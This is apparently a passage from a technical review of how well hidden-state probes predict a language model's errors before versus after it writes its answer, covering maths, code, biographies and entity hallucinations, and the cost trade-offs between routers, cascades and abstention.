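The probe's score can't come from reading a stated answer, apart from two test solutions with an answer format that the filter missed. But it is no better than DeBERTa's, so the information may also be in the text. (DeBERTa's result is fragile. When Kirin graded solutions by the first final answer they gave instead of the last, it fell to 0.523.)

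Difficulty explains much of the early signal here too. On a second set of 1,164 questions, a baseline using token probabilities and simple facts about the question scored 0.681, and a probe on the hidden states scored 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised its score to 0.734, but the interval for this gain included zero. The comparison favours the baseline, because one of its facts was which option was correct, and nobody would know that about a new question.

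The gain of 0.049 from adding the first 48 tokens to a baseline with the question-only state is fragile too. Kirin found that it depended on how the questions were randomly divided during training, and the interval excluded zero in only 22 of 31 divisions.

Waiting until the final-answer line added little more. On the first set, the hidden states before that line scored 0.782, compared with 0.758 after 48 tokens, even though many solutions had already stated their answer before the line. The two scores cover different solutions because the early test left out those with an early answer. Kirin also averaged the hidden states over all tokens, which may dilute a signal that is strongest at the answer.

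Another check suggests that the early hidden states contain more information about the question than about the answer the model will give. Kirin trained a probe to predict which option the model would choose. On 155 wrong solutions, the probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's actual choice only 17% of the time. When two solutions to the same question ended in different options, the probe predicted each solution's option no better than chance.

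### Solutions that run out of room

Researchers usually limit the length of a solution and normally count it as wrong if the model reaches the limit without answering. A probe may then learn to predict which solutions will be too long.

In Kirin's GSM8K experiments, 60.6% of the looped model's answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the solutions that gave a readable answer were correct. Many of the original "errors" were therefore unfinished solutions. On the logic task, Kirin left unreadable answers out of the main test. A separate probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.713, which solutions would lack a readable answer.

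David limited solutions to 512 tokens, although models like Qwen3-8B often write much longer ones in reasoning mode. The 566 solutions that reached the limit were probably unfinished, and most of them counted as wrong. The AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens may therefore partly measure how well the probe predicts solution length. Afzal and colleagues used the same limit, and their Olympiad solutions averaged 368 to 402 tokens, so many of these may also have been cut short.

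Truncation can widen or narrow the gap. Hard questions tend to need long solutions, which helps the question-only probe. A late probe can detect that the text stops mid-calculation, which helps it even more if the token it reads shows this clearly. Raising the length limit, or scoring unfinished solutions separately, would show how much of each score comes from predicting mistakes rather than truncation.

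### Longer reasoning weakens the early prediction

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested how a model's reasoning effort affects question-only prediction. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high reasoning settings. At each setting, they trained probes to predict whether the majority of five sampled answers would be right. The scores are averages over MATH, GSM8K and AIME-2025, a set of competition problems.

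| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Small neural network | Word frequencies in the question | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The linear probe's score fell by 0.14 from low to high effort. The neural network scored 0.76 at high effort, so Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the hidden state still contains the information, but in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

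Other results in the same paper make this doubtful. On E2H-AMC, a set of about 4,000 problems from US school competitions, the probes were used to rank questions by the share of sampled answers that were right. The linear probe's rank correlation with the true order fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort, and the neural network's fell from 0.44 to 0.11. If the information were present in nonlinear form, the network should have done better on this task too. The network's 0.76 may be partly luck, because AIME-2025 has only 30 problems and appears to count for a third of the average.

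The failures that remain at high effort also seem harder to predict from the question by any method. The classifier based on word frequencies lost 0.10, even though it doesn't use the model's hidden states. A model that reasons for longer solves more of the obviously hard problems, and its remaining failures may depend more on slips in its reasoning. If so, part of the linear probe's loss comes from a change in which problems the model fails, and part may come from the model doing more of the work after reading the question.

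Question-only probes on the hidden states could still rank the E2H-AMC problems by their difficulty for human students, with a correlation of 0.83 or 0.84 at every setting. But human difficulty became a worse predictor of which problems the model would get wrong.

If longer reasoning makes failures harder to predict from the question, the gap between early and late probes should widen, unless late probes weaken by as much. Zhang and colleagues give some reason to think they don't. On MATH, a late probe worked much better on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained for long reasoning, than on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But they did not test early probes, and Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test late ones. A direct test would score both kinds of probe on GPT-OSS-20B at all three reasoning settings.

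### Code before the first token

Programs are easier to grade than most answers, because researchers can run them on a set of tests. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of coding contest problems. The model's first program passed the tests on 40.1% of the tasks. A linear probe at the last prompt token predicted, with an AUROC of 0.881, which tasks the model would pass.

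Tasks with long descriptions are often hard, and prompt length alone scored 0.657. Di Cicco therefore removed the linear effect of length from each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state and retrained the probe, which still scored 0.842. More flexible models given only prompt length scored no higher than 0.657.

Di Cicco chose the layer without using the test tasks, so the choice did not inflate the score. But the reported margin of ±0.008 is too narrow, because it comes from 50 ways of splitting the same 444 tasks. A standard formula for a sample of this size gives about ±0.035.

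Length is also only a small part of difficulty. The tasks are labelled easy, medium or hard, but Di Cicco did not test how well these labels predict success, or how well the probe predicts it within each group. The probe may have learned mainly to recognise hard tasks.

Results from Lugoloobi and colleagues support this concern. They used question-only probes on LiveCodeBench to predict whether at least one of five programs would pass, and compared these probes with a classifier that used only word frequencies in the task description.

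| Model | Tasks solved | Hidden-state probe | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 77% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 77% | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Using the hidden states raised the score by at most 0.06 over a simple method that used only the words, and did not raise it at all for the DeepSeek model. Scores were highest for the weakest models, which could solve only a small group of easy tasks that were probably recognisable. At high reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B solved 79% of the tasks and the probe scored 0.69, so the score fell much less with increasing effort than it did on maths.

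Another of Di Cicco's results helps explain why early prediction works so well on these tasks. After a failed attempt, the model saw its own program and the error message and could try again up to four times. It fixed only 20 of the 266 failed programs, so its chance of success on most of the tasks it failed was probably close to zero from the start. When the chances are near 0 or 1, a predictor that sees only the question can be very accurate.

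Di Cicco reports no score for a probe that reads the finished program, so the results on the 444 tasks don't show how much accuracy is lost by predicting early. He cites two studies that probed the hidden states of finished code, but their scores come from other models and tasks and can't replace the missing one. The early AUROC is 0.881, so a late probe could improve it by at most 0.119. The coding agents of Kaddour and colleagues don't provide the missing comparison either, because they gave their confidence in words.

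A matched comparison would need little extra work. Researchers would save the hidden state at the end of each program, train a second, late probe on it and compare both probes on the same test results. The late probe matters mainly for code without tests, or with tests too weak to catch most mistakes, because otherwise a system can run the tests on the finished program.

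## Open-ended text: predicting how many errors and finding them

A program passes its tests or fails them, but a long factual answer is usually right in some places and wrong in others. Suppose a model writes a biography of a little-known painter that makes ten claims, and gets the birth year, the teacher and a prize wrong. A question-only predictor could at best have estimated that about three claims in ten would be false. It could not have identified which ones, because the model hadn't written them yet.

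If the predictor gives every claim a 0.7 chance of being true, it predicts the error rate exactly. But it gives the same score to both claims in all 21 true-false pairs, so its AUROC within the biography is 0.5, and its Brier score is 0.21. To do better, a predictor has to read the text and, for example, give the birth year a lower score than the painter's nationality.

When the model samples its text, even the number of errors depends partly on chance. If each of ten claims has an independent 0.3 chance of being false, the count averages three, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The share of false claims has a standard deviation of 0.14 with ten claims and 0.06 with sixty, so the error rate is easier to predict for a long text than for a short one. The extra length doesn't make it easier to tell which claims are false.

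### Estimating what a model knows about a person

In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) predicted a model's error rate from the name of a person, place or work. They prompted the model with "This document describes" followed by the name, and took the hidden states at the name's last token from three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way through the model. They rescaled and averaged these states, then trained a logistic probe on the result to predict the share of correct answers or claims.

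One version of the probe predicted how many factual questions about the subject the model would answer correctly. It used 3,472 subjects with about five questions each. The other version predicted the FActScore of a biography the model wrote, which is the share of its claims that the person's Wikipedia page supports. A language model splits the biography into short claims and checks each one against the page. Pythia-12B's text about George Washington, for example, contained 35 claims and scored 0.74. One unsupported claim was that he studied at the College of William and Mary.

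Across six models, the correlation between the probe's predictions and accuracy on the questions was 0.58 to 0.68. For biographies, it was 0.66 for Vicuna-13B and 0.77 for Pythia-12B. The probe trained on questions also predicted the biography scores, with a correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that short answers and long texts depend on much the same knowledge.

The biography results are less certain than the question results. The p-value for Vicuna implies a test set of only about 40 people, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.81. Gottesman and Geva describe a person's popularity, measured in Wikipedia page views, as a much weaker predictor. But they report in a footnote that the logarithm of page views reached 0.65 for Vicuna, almost the same as the probe.

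The FActScore labels are also noisy. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared them with human judgements of 786 claims and found only 70% agreement, mainly because many true facts do not appear on the one page the method checks. Obscure people tend to have short pages, so a probe could do well partly by predicting how long a person's page is.

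Gottesman and Geva point out that their probe might estimate 55% of what a model writes about Napoleon will be true, but can't predict whether the model will correctly name the military academy he attended. The probe also needs a named subject, which a question such as how exercise influences mental health doesn't have.

Another experiment by Gottesman and Geva shows that a model's stored knowledge can differ from what it writes. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on text about one subject at a time, and its accuracy on some other subjects fell. For 85 such subjects, average accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24, while the probe's average score barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.49. They recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy by moving hidden states past the later layers, so the knowledge was still there, but the later layers no longer turned it into correct answers. A question-only probe on the middle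 layers can miss this kind of failure, but someone reading the answer might notice it.

### Fifteen kinds of writing task

In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested question-only prediction on a much wider range of tasks. They had Llama-2-7B respond to prompts from more than 700 datasets in 15 categories, including translation, summarisation, dialogue and question answering. A small neural network used Llama's hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether the response would be faithful or hallucinated, with an average accuracy of 84.32%.

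Three automatic measures produced the labels, which no person checked. Rouge-L counts the words that a response shares with a reference answer, a natural language inference model classifies whether one text follows from the other, and QuestEval uses questions about the texts to compare them. A response was labeled faithful if the inference model classified it as following and both other scores were above their medians, and hallucinated if the model classified it as not following and both other scores were below their medians.

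The rule does not label responses on which the measures conflict. If Ji and colleagues left these out, as the rule implies, the test lacked many of the hardest cases and the reported accuracy is too high. The labels also penalise good responses that differ from the reference. Title generation had the highest rate of "hallucination", which Ji and colleagues attribute to the lack of a single correct title.

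In Ji and colleagues' results, the predictor was most accurate on number conversion, at 96.00%. It was less accurate on dialogue (74.22%) than on translation (76.90%), although they name translation as the task where it did worst. Dialogue allows many good replies, so poor labels may explain part of its low score.

Some of the success probably came from recognising the type of prompt. The translation category combined 394 datasets in many language pairs, and a predictor could learn which pairs Llama-2 translates badly. On data-to-text prompts, a simple cut-off on how improbable the prompt is under the model gave 92.08% accuracy. The predictor also transferred poorly between categories. After training on translation, it was right on only 37.50% of question-answering prompts.

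Ji and colleagues expect that a method that also uses the response would do better, but they did not test one. Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) tested such a method in *FactCheckmate*, but only on short answers. They trained small neural networks on the averaged, maximum or last hidden state of the prompt, with or without the answer. Across thirteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, the networks' average accuracy on search questions was 73.8% from the question alone and 76.8% with the answer. Removing the last three tokens of the question reduced accuracy to 68.8%, a larger change than adding the answer made. On GSM8K, adding the answer improved accuracy by only 0.3 points on average. The prompts contained worked examples and the grading required an exact match, so neither result shows how much the text of a long answer would help.

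### Finding false names and dates

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect false entities, such as names, dates and citations, as a model writes. They chose entities because each one occupies specific tokens in the text. The probe scores each token as it appears, so it can predict errors in the whole answer before the answer is finished, but it scores each entity only after the model has written it.

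To label the training data, Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in each answer and searched the web for evidence. Entities counted as false if the evidence contradicted them or was insufficient. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the same method found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

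The probe is linear and reads a layer near the end of the model. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because often only one token is wrong, such as the last digits of a year. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. Unlike a linear probe, these can change what the model writes. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B on two sets of long answers. The probes were not trained on HealthBench, a set of medical questions.

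| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.706 | 0.645 |
| Token entropy | 0.712 | 0.647 |
| Semantic entropy, adapted to long text | 0.714 | 0.604 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.905 | 0.906 |

On LongFact, the stronger probe found 72% of the false entities while flagging 10% of the true ones. At those rates, if each claim in the painter's biography depended on one entity, the probe would flag on average 2.2 of the three false claims and 0.7 of the seven true ones. A question-only predictor that flagged three claims at random would flag on average 0.9 false claims and 2.1 true ones.

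The probes can miss errors that wrongly link two real entities, such as naming one real painter as the student of another who never taught. The labelling method sometimes caught these errors by marking a whole phrase. Noise in the labels also makes the exact scores uncertain.

Linear probes trained on short TriviaQA answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than probes trained on long text, and training on more trivia questions did not close the gap. Probes trained on long text scored less than 0.05 lower on trivia than probes trained on trivia. Much of the evidence on late predictors comes from short answers, so it may overstate how well the same probes would work on long ones.

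### Do early mistakes cause later ones?

If one false claim makes another more likely, the number of errors depends partly on chance events during writing, which can't be predicted from the question alone. In the example with independent errors, the count had a standard deviation of 1.4. If the first claim instead determined whether all the others were true, so that 30% of the biographies were entirely false and the rest entirely true, the average would still be three false claims, but the standard deviation would be 4.6.

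Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect in biographies written by GPT-4o. The correlation between errors in neighbouring claims was only about 0.1, and it disappeared for claims further apart. In the ten-claim example, a correlation of this size would raise the standard deviation from 1.4 to about 1.6.

They also changed facts in the first sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue from there. The table shows the percentage of claims that were true.

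| Start of the biography | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 92.0 | 90.8 |
| Falsified | 83.0 | 91.5 | 91.2 |

Starting with the wrong date of birth did almost no damage to the rest of the biography. But few facts about an actor's life depend on when he was born, and starting with the wrong profession might lead to more errors.

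Longer biographies contained a higher share of errors, with the share of true claims falling from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. When it wrote 200 words on each of two parts of a person's life, instead of 400 words on one, the share of true claims was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher. A question-only predictor can account for subject and length because the prompt specifies them. It can also predict higher accuracy for the opening sentence than for the rest.

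Mistakes seem to spread more in long mechanical tasks. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks such as multiplying matrices or predicting what a program returns. These tasks have exactly one correct output, so every unit of an answer, such as one number in a matrix, could be graded without a human or model judge. Once 15% of the earlier units were wrong, later units were right only about half the time.

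This pattern alone doesn't show that mistakes cause other mistakes, since a hard problem produces errors early and late. The grading also compared units by position, so if a model skipped one item, most of the later ones would count as wrong.

To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, Amit and colleagues edited the models' own answers. The task was to replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). They corrupted correct letters or repaired wrong ones, then had the model rewrite a later letter. Corrupting the earlier text made the next letter more likely to be wrong, even though the right letter depends only on the input. The share of errors in the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters, and corrupting letters lowered accuracy more than repairing them raised it.

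Length had a separate effect, which almost stopped growing after about 67 letters. An early predictor could account for the length of the DNA sequence, which is known from the prompt, but not for a chance error that leads to others. Amit and colleagues made these edits only in the DNA task, so we don't know whether errors spread as easily in their other tasks. The two studies suggest that, because errors accumulate, an early predictor misses more of the risk in long repetitive outputs than in factual prose.

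### Scores for whole texts and for single claims

The difference between a document-level score and a claim-level score has no meaning, even if both come from the same texts, because they measure different things. The correlation of 0.77 for Pythia-12B measures how well a probe ranks people by the accuracy of their biographies, while the AUROC of 0.867 for Llama-3.3-70B measures how well a probe ranks single entities.

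Suppose the model also writes a biography with seven false claims out of ten, and a question-only predictor gets both error rates exactly right. Its document-level score is then perfect. To score the predictor on claims, we can assign each claim its biography's predicted error rate. The 20 claims form 100 pairs of a true and a false claim. The predictor ranks 49 of these pairs correctly, ranks 9 incorrectly and ties on 42, so its claim-level AUROC is 0.70 overall but still 0.5 within each biography.

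Obeso and colleagues report AUROCs over all the entities in a test set, so detecting prompts that produce many errors may also have raised their probes' scores.

*Embedding Trust* (2025) explains that the usual way of grading long answers, claim by claim, takes several model calls per answer and scales poorly with length. Scoring the same texts at both levels therefore takes a lot of computation.

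*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) measures calibration for both individual claims and whole answers. It estimates a confidence for each claim, then combines these into one confidence for the answer. Both measurements use the finished text, so comparing them shows the effect of scoring whole answers instead of claims, not the effect of waiting until the answer is written.

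Amit and colleagues also scored the same outputs using token probabilities and confidence stated in words. Confidence ranked whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix, much better than it ranked single units across all answers. When they compared single units only within the same answer, many models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7, so their confidence was often little better than chance at locating a mistake. The study did not include trained probes, which might have done better.

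To measure how much accuracy is lost by not waiting, a researcher could train an early and a late probe to predict the share of false claims in an answer, and score both on the same answers. The labelled answers that Obeso and colleagues released would be enough for this. The researcher would only have to add a probe at the last prompt token and average the token-level scores over each answer.

Such a test should include reasoning models. Amit and colleagues compared pairs of models whose only difference was that one had reasoning training or was prompted to reason step by step. Reasoning made the answers more accurate but lowered the AUROC of the models' confidence by 23.3% on average. Lugoloobi and colleagues found a similar decline in question-only probes as reasoning effort increased, so longer reasoning may weaken predictions made both before and after the answer.

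## Routing and abstention: what the lost accuracy costs in use

A less accurate prediction can still be the better choice if it saves enough computation. A system with a small model and a large one that takes more computation can use predictions in two ways. A router uses a pre-generation predictor to estimate from the question alone whether the small model will succeed, then sends the question to one of the two models. A cascade has the small model answer first, uses a post-generation predictor to judge that answer, and passes the question to the large model if the answer looks doubtful.

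### The same 1,000 questions in a router and a cascade

Suppose the small model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and the large model gets all of them right (the numbers are invented). Both predictors wrongly flag 180 (30%) of the questions the small model gets right. The early predictor catches 70% of the small model's 400 errors, and the late one catches 85%.

The router sends 180 + 280 = 460 questions to the large model and 540 to the small one. If an answer costs 1 from the small model and 20 from the large one, the total cost is 540 + 9,200 = 9,740, and 120 errors remain. The cascade runs the small model on all 1,000 questions and then sends 180 + 340 = 520 of them to the large model. Its total cost is 1,000 + 10,400 = 11,400, and 60 errors remain.

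The cascade therefore costs 1,660 more than the router and prevents 60 more errors, or about 28 per additional error prevented. Only 460 of the extra cost comes from the small model's answers to questions where the router would have skipped it, and the other 1,200 comes from the large model answering 60 more questions.

The result changes if the small model's answers cost 10 each.

| Cost of a small answer | Router (120 errors) | Cascade (60 errors) | Large model only (no errors) |
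|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,740 | 11,400 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 14,600 | 20,400 | 20,000 |

In the second case, the cascade costs more than sending every question to the large model, so it is not worth using, however good its predictor is.

In the first case the router spent less than the cascade, so the two should also be compared at equal cost. Each extra question sent to the large model adds 19 to the bill, so with the cascade's budget of 11,400 the router could flag about 547 questions instead of 460. Of the first 460, 61% were errors. If the predictor flags the riskiest questions first, the 87 extra ones should include at most 53 errors. They should also include at least 19, the number that a random choice from the remaining questions would catch. The router would then leave between 67 and 101 errors, compared with the cascade's 60. Waiting still leaves fewer errors at equal cost, but perhaps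 only slightly fewer.

*Doing More with Less* (2025), a survey of routing methods, calls cascades less optimal by definition because they sometimes generate several answers to one question. The example shows that whether cascades are less optimal depends on the price of those answers.

A cascade's cost rises quickly if the late predictor needs several samples. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) shows that a cascade is cheaper than always using the large model only if the large model's answer costs more than $k/(1-r)$ times as much as one from the small model, where $k$ is the number of answers the small model writes per question and $r$ is the share of questions the cascade passes on. With ten samples, as semantic entropy often uses, the ratio must exceed 11.1 when the cascade passes on 10% of questions and 14.3 when it passes on 30%. In the invented example, ten samples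 at a cost of 1 each would raise the cascade's total cost to 20,400, the same as with a small model that costs 10 per answer.

### Why AUROC does not settle the choice

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a system uses only one. If a higher score always means a higher risk, the early predictor in the example could have an AUROC from 0.70 to 0.82, and the late one from 0.775 to 0.91. The early predictor could therefore have the higher AUROC and still catch fewer errors at the threshold the system uses.

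AUROC also ignores the large model. Passing on a question helps only if the large model gets it right. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived a formula for the accuracy gained by passing on the questions with the lowest scores instead of the same number at random. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the shares of questions that the small and large models get right, and let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the AUROCs with which the same score predicts each model's success. Averaged over all possible shares of questions passed on, the gain is

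$$a_1(1-a_1)\left(A_1-\tfrac12\right)-a_2(1-a_2)\left(A_2-\tfrac12\right).$$

Suppose the small model is right on 60% of questions and the large one on 80%. A score that predicts the small model's success with an AUROC of 0.8 and the large model's with an AUROC of 0.5 gains 7.2 percentage points. If the AUROC is 0.8 for both models, the gain is only 2.4 points, because many of the questions passed to the large model are too hard for it too. A score with AUROCs of 0.7 for the small model and 0.5 for the large one gains 4.8 points, twice as much, although it is worse at predicting the small model's errors.

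This probably hurts early predictors more than late ones. Much of what a question-only predictor detects is general difficulty, which both models share, while a late predictor can also detect a slip that only the small model made. If so, the difference in AUROC between early and late predictors understates the benefit of waiting. However, the formula compares accuracy at equal shares of questions passed on to the large model, and a cascade uses more compute than a router at the same share.

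One remedy is to train the predictor on how much the large model would improve the result. Bouchard did this using a late predictor with embeddings of the question and answer. Training it on the difference between the two models' grades, instead of the small model's grade alone, raised the cascade's gain over the best single model within the budget from 5.3 to 7.2 points on TriviaQA and from 4.7 to 7.3 on LiveCodeBench. On MMLU, the gain stayed at 2.3 points. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) uses a similar target and subtracts the chance that the large model replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

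### Savings from question-only probes

Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router for maths problems with five options: two models with 7 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Each option has its own question-only probe, which predicts its chance of success, $\hat p$. The router picks the option with the highest $\hat p-\lambda \hat c$, where $\hat c$ is the option's average cost and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. The chosen option generates five answers, and a majority vote decides the final one. The results below are for the MATH test set, with costs based on a commercial provider's prices.

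| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort only | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort only | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Probe router, $\lambda=0.10$ | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Probe router, $\lambda=0.02$ | 92.8% | $20.46 |
| Agreement among answers from all five options | 92.4% | $77.88 |
| Router with perfect knowledge | 95.7% | $6.44 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the router saves up to 70% compared with using high effort for every problem. But using medium effort for every problem saves 71% and loses only 0.6 points of accuracy, without a probe. Compared with medium effort, the router gains 0.7 points and costs 7% more.

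A second test gives a more useful figure. There the router chose only between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, and it matched the accuracy of medium effort at 17% lower cost. (Lugoloobi and colleagues call this set-up a cascade, but it reads only the question.)

On GSM8K, the router gained nothing over always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 94.5% of the problems for $0.43. On AIME 2025, it matched the strongest option's 93.3% at about 35% lower cost, but that test has only 30 problems. The savings also depend on using the value of $\lambda$ that matched the baseline, so someone who had to choose $\lambda$ in advance might save less.

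The agreement-based method had all five options generate all their answers before it chose one. Its results show what late information can add, but it uses far more compute than a cascade, which stops as soon as an answer looks good enough. On MATH, it was no more accurate than the probe router at its best. On GSM8K, it reached 95.8%, more than a percentage point above the probe router.

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a router based on its question-only detector. The detector runs while the small model writes, so switching to a stronger model delays the answer by less than the time needed to write one token. On new datasets, the detector's AUROC was mostly 0.72 to 0.88, slightly lower than when the detector also reads the answer. The paper claims that the router improves correctness but gives no accuracy or cost for the whole system, so the router's savings are unknown.

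### Routers against cascades at equal cost

In *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) compared routers and cascades over the same range of budgets. They argue that a cascade is worth using only if the estimate made after the answer is much better than the one made before it. Otherwise, a system should send the question straight to the most suitable model.

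They also tested a combination called cascade routing, which can start with any model and, after each answer, stop or choose another. The scores below are accuracies averaged over all budgets. The baseline splits questions at random between the single models that offer the best value.

| Test | Random split | Router | Cascade | Cascade routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench, ten models | 40.5 | 40.5 | 53.2 | 54.1 |
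| Maths and code, Qwen models | 45.2 | 58.2 | 52.6 | 58.2 |
| Multiple choice, Llama models | 74.3 | 74.9 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma models | 61.7 | 64.4 | 62.8 | 64.8 |
| Reasoning, Llama models | 79.1 | 79.3 | 79.2 | 79.9 |
| Reasoning, Gemma models | 54.1 | 58.4 | 56.2 | 59.7 |

In the first two tests, one of the predictors was nearly ideal. On SWE-Bench, a set of software repairs, the cascade could run the real software tests on each finished repair, so its late estimate was perfect. The router did no better than the random split. In the test that mixed maths and code, the system had information on which benchmark each question came from and could choose between models specialised in maths or code. This made the early choice easy, and the router beat the cascade by 5.6 points.

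The other four tests are closer to ordinary use, because the late estimate relied on token probabilities. The router scored higher in three and the cascade in one, by 0.1 to 2.2 points, so on these tasks the late estimates rarely justified generating the extra answers. Dekoninck and colleagues did not use hidden-state probes, which often predict errors better than token probabilities do, so a cascade with a good late probe might do better, as might a router with a good early one.

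Bouchard's results are more favourable to cascades, but they compare cascades with the best single model, not with a router. With thresholds tuned for each budget, two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points on five benchmarks. Allowing more than two models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points.

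### Declining to answer

If no larger model is available, the system can withhold answers that it expects to be wrong. In the invented example, with the early predictor, the small model would answer 540 questions and get 120 (22%) wrong. With the late predictor, it would write 1,000 answers and deliver 480, of which 60 (12.5%) would be wrong. Both systems would deliver 420 right answers, so waiting halves the number of wrong answers delivered but requires the model to write 460 more answers.

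Measured results for question-only abstention are harder to trust. Bhatnagar and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 85.7% to 91.6% when they rejected the lowest-scoring fifth of questions. But in their own data, the model's accuracy on this dataset is 56.7%, so even a perfect detector could raise it only to 70.9% by rejecting a fifth of the questions. The reported figures may come from an easier subset, or they may measure how often the detector was right.

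Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, asked whether the small model in a cascade should be able to abstain, or only the large one. Their "early" abstention still happens after the small model answers, so it uses a post-generation predictor. It saves the cost of running the large model on questions that both models would probably get wrong.

In their example, a large model declines 30% of questions. The small model's confidence identifies a fifth of these, and four in five of the questions it flags are ones the large model would decline. The system then stops 7.5% of all questions before they reach the large model. If an answer from the large model costs ten times as much as one from the small model, this cuts the total cost by 6.75% and raises the share of declined questions only from 30% to 31.5%.

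In tests with 16 pairs of models on six benchmarks, letting the small model decline questions too (early abstention) lowered cost by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0% on average, compared with cascades in which only the large model could decline. But the share of questions declined also rose by 4.1 percentage points, which by itself lowers cost and errors. Zellinger and colleagues therefore also report a weighted sum of errors, cost and declined questions, averaged over many weightings. This combined loss fell by only 2.2%. Without XSum, a summarisation task, the average fall was 1.2%, and on TriviaQA the loss rose by 2.0%.

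The benefit was largest when cost mattered a lot and declining a question mattered little. A question-only predictor could also save the cost of the small model's answer, but this adds little to the saving when the large model costs at least ten times as much. The predictor would also be unable to use any information in that answer.

### An early check followed by a late one

A system can use both predictors with little extra computation, because the model computes both hidden states anyway. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this for models that run locally, where no stronger outside model can help. Its system tries different methods of answering, starting with the one that needs the least computation. Before each method except the last, an early probe estimates the chance of success, and the system skips the method if that chance is too low. If the system generates an answer,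 it uses a late probe to decide whether to accept the answer or try the next method. If it accepts none of the answers, the question can go to a person.

Alkiek and colleagues also fine-tuned the model so that both hidden states predict correctness better. In their first test, Qwen 3.5 4B could either answer directly or reason first. The table shows accuracy and average time per question on two sets of medical questions and on BBH, a set of general reasoning problems. Self-REF is a cascade in which the model states its confidence with a special token after each answer.

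| Method | MedQA | MedMCQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 78.8%, 9.8 s | 63.6%, 7.8 s | 82.2%, 5.7 s |
| Always reason first | 86.2%, 81.0 s | 68.6%, 66.4 s | 90.6%, 44.9 s |
| Self-REF | 84.5%, 45.0 s | 66.7%, 33.9 s | 85.7%, 12.2 s |
| HARISSA | 85.7%, 33.0 s | 68.5%, 38.4 s | 88.7%, 11.7 s |

On average, HARISSA was 0.8 points less accurate than always reasoning first. The paper describes it as 2.7 times faster, which is the average of the speedups on the three tasks. Comparing the total time for all three tasks gives a factor of 2.3.

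Alkiek and colleagues attribute this saving to the late probe, which sends a question for reasoning only when the direct answer looks wrong. This fits the invented example, because a direct answer takes about an eighth as long as a reasoned one, so skipping the direct answer saves little time.

The early probe should matter more when the faster options save less time. In a second test, the system could choose among four sizes of Qwen 3.5, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, all answering directly. On MedQA, the system got 81.8% right in 11.6 seconds per question, while the two rival cascades, FrugalGPT and Self-REF, got 69.4% and 69.7% in 11.4 seconds. Alkiek and colleagues attribute this lead to the early probe, which skips the sizes it predicts will fail.

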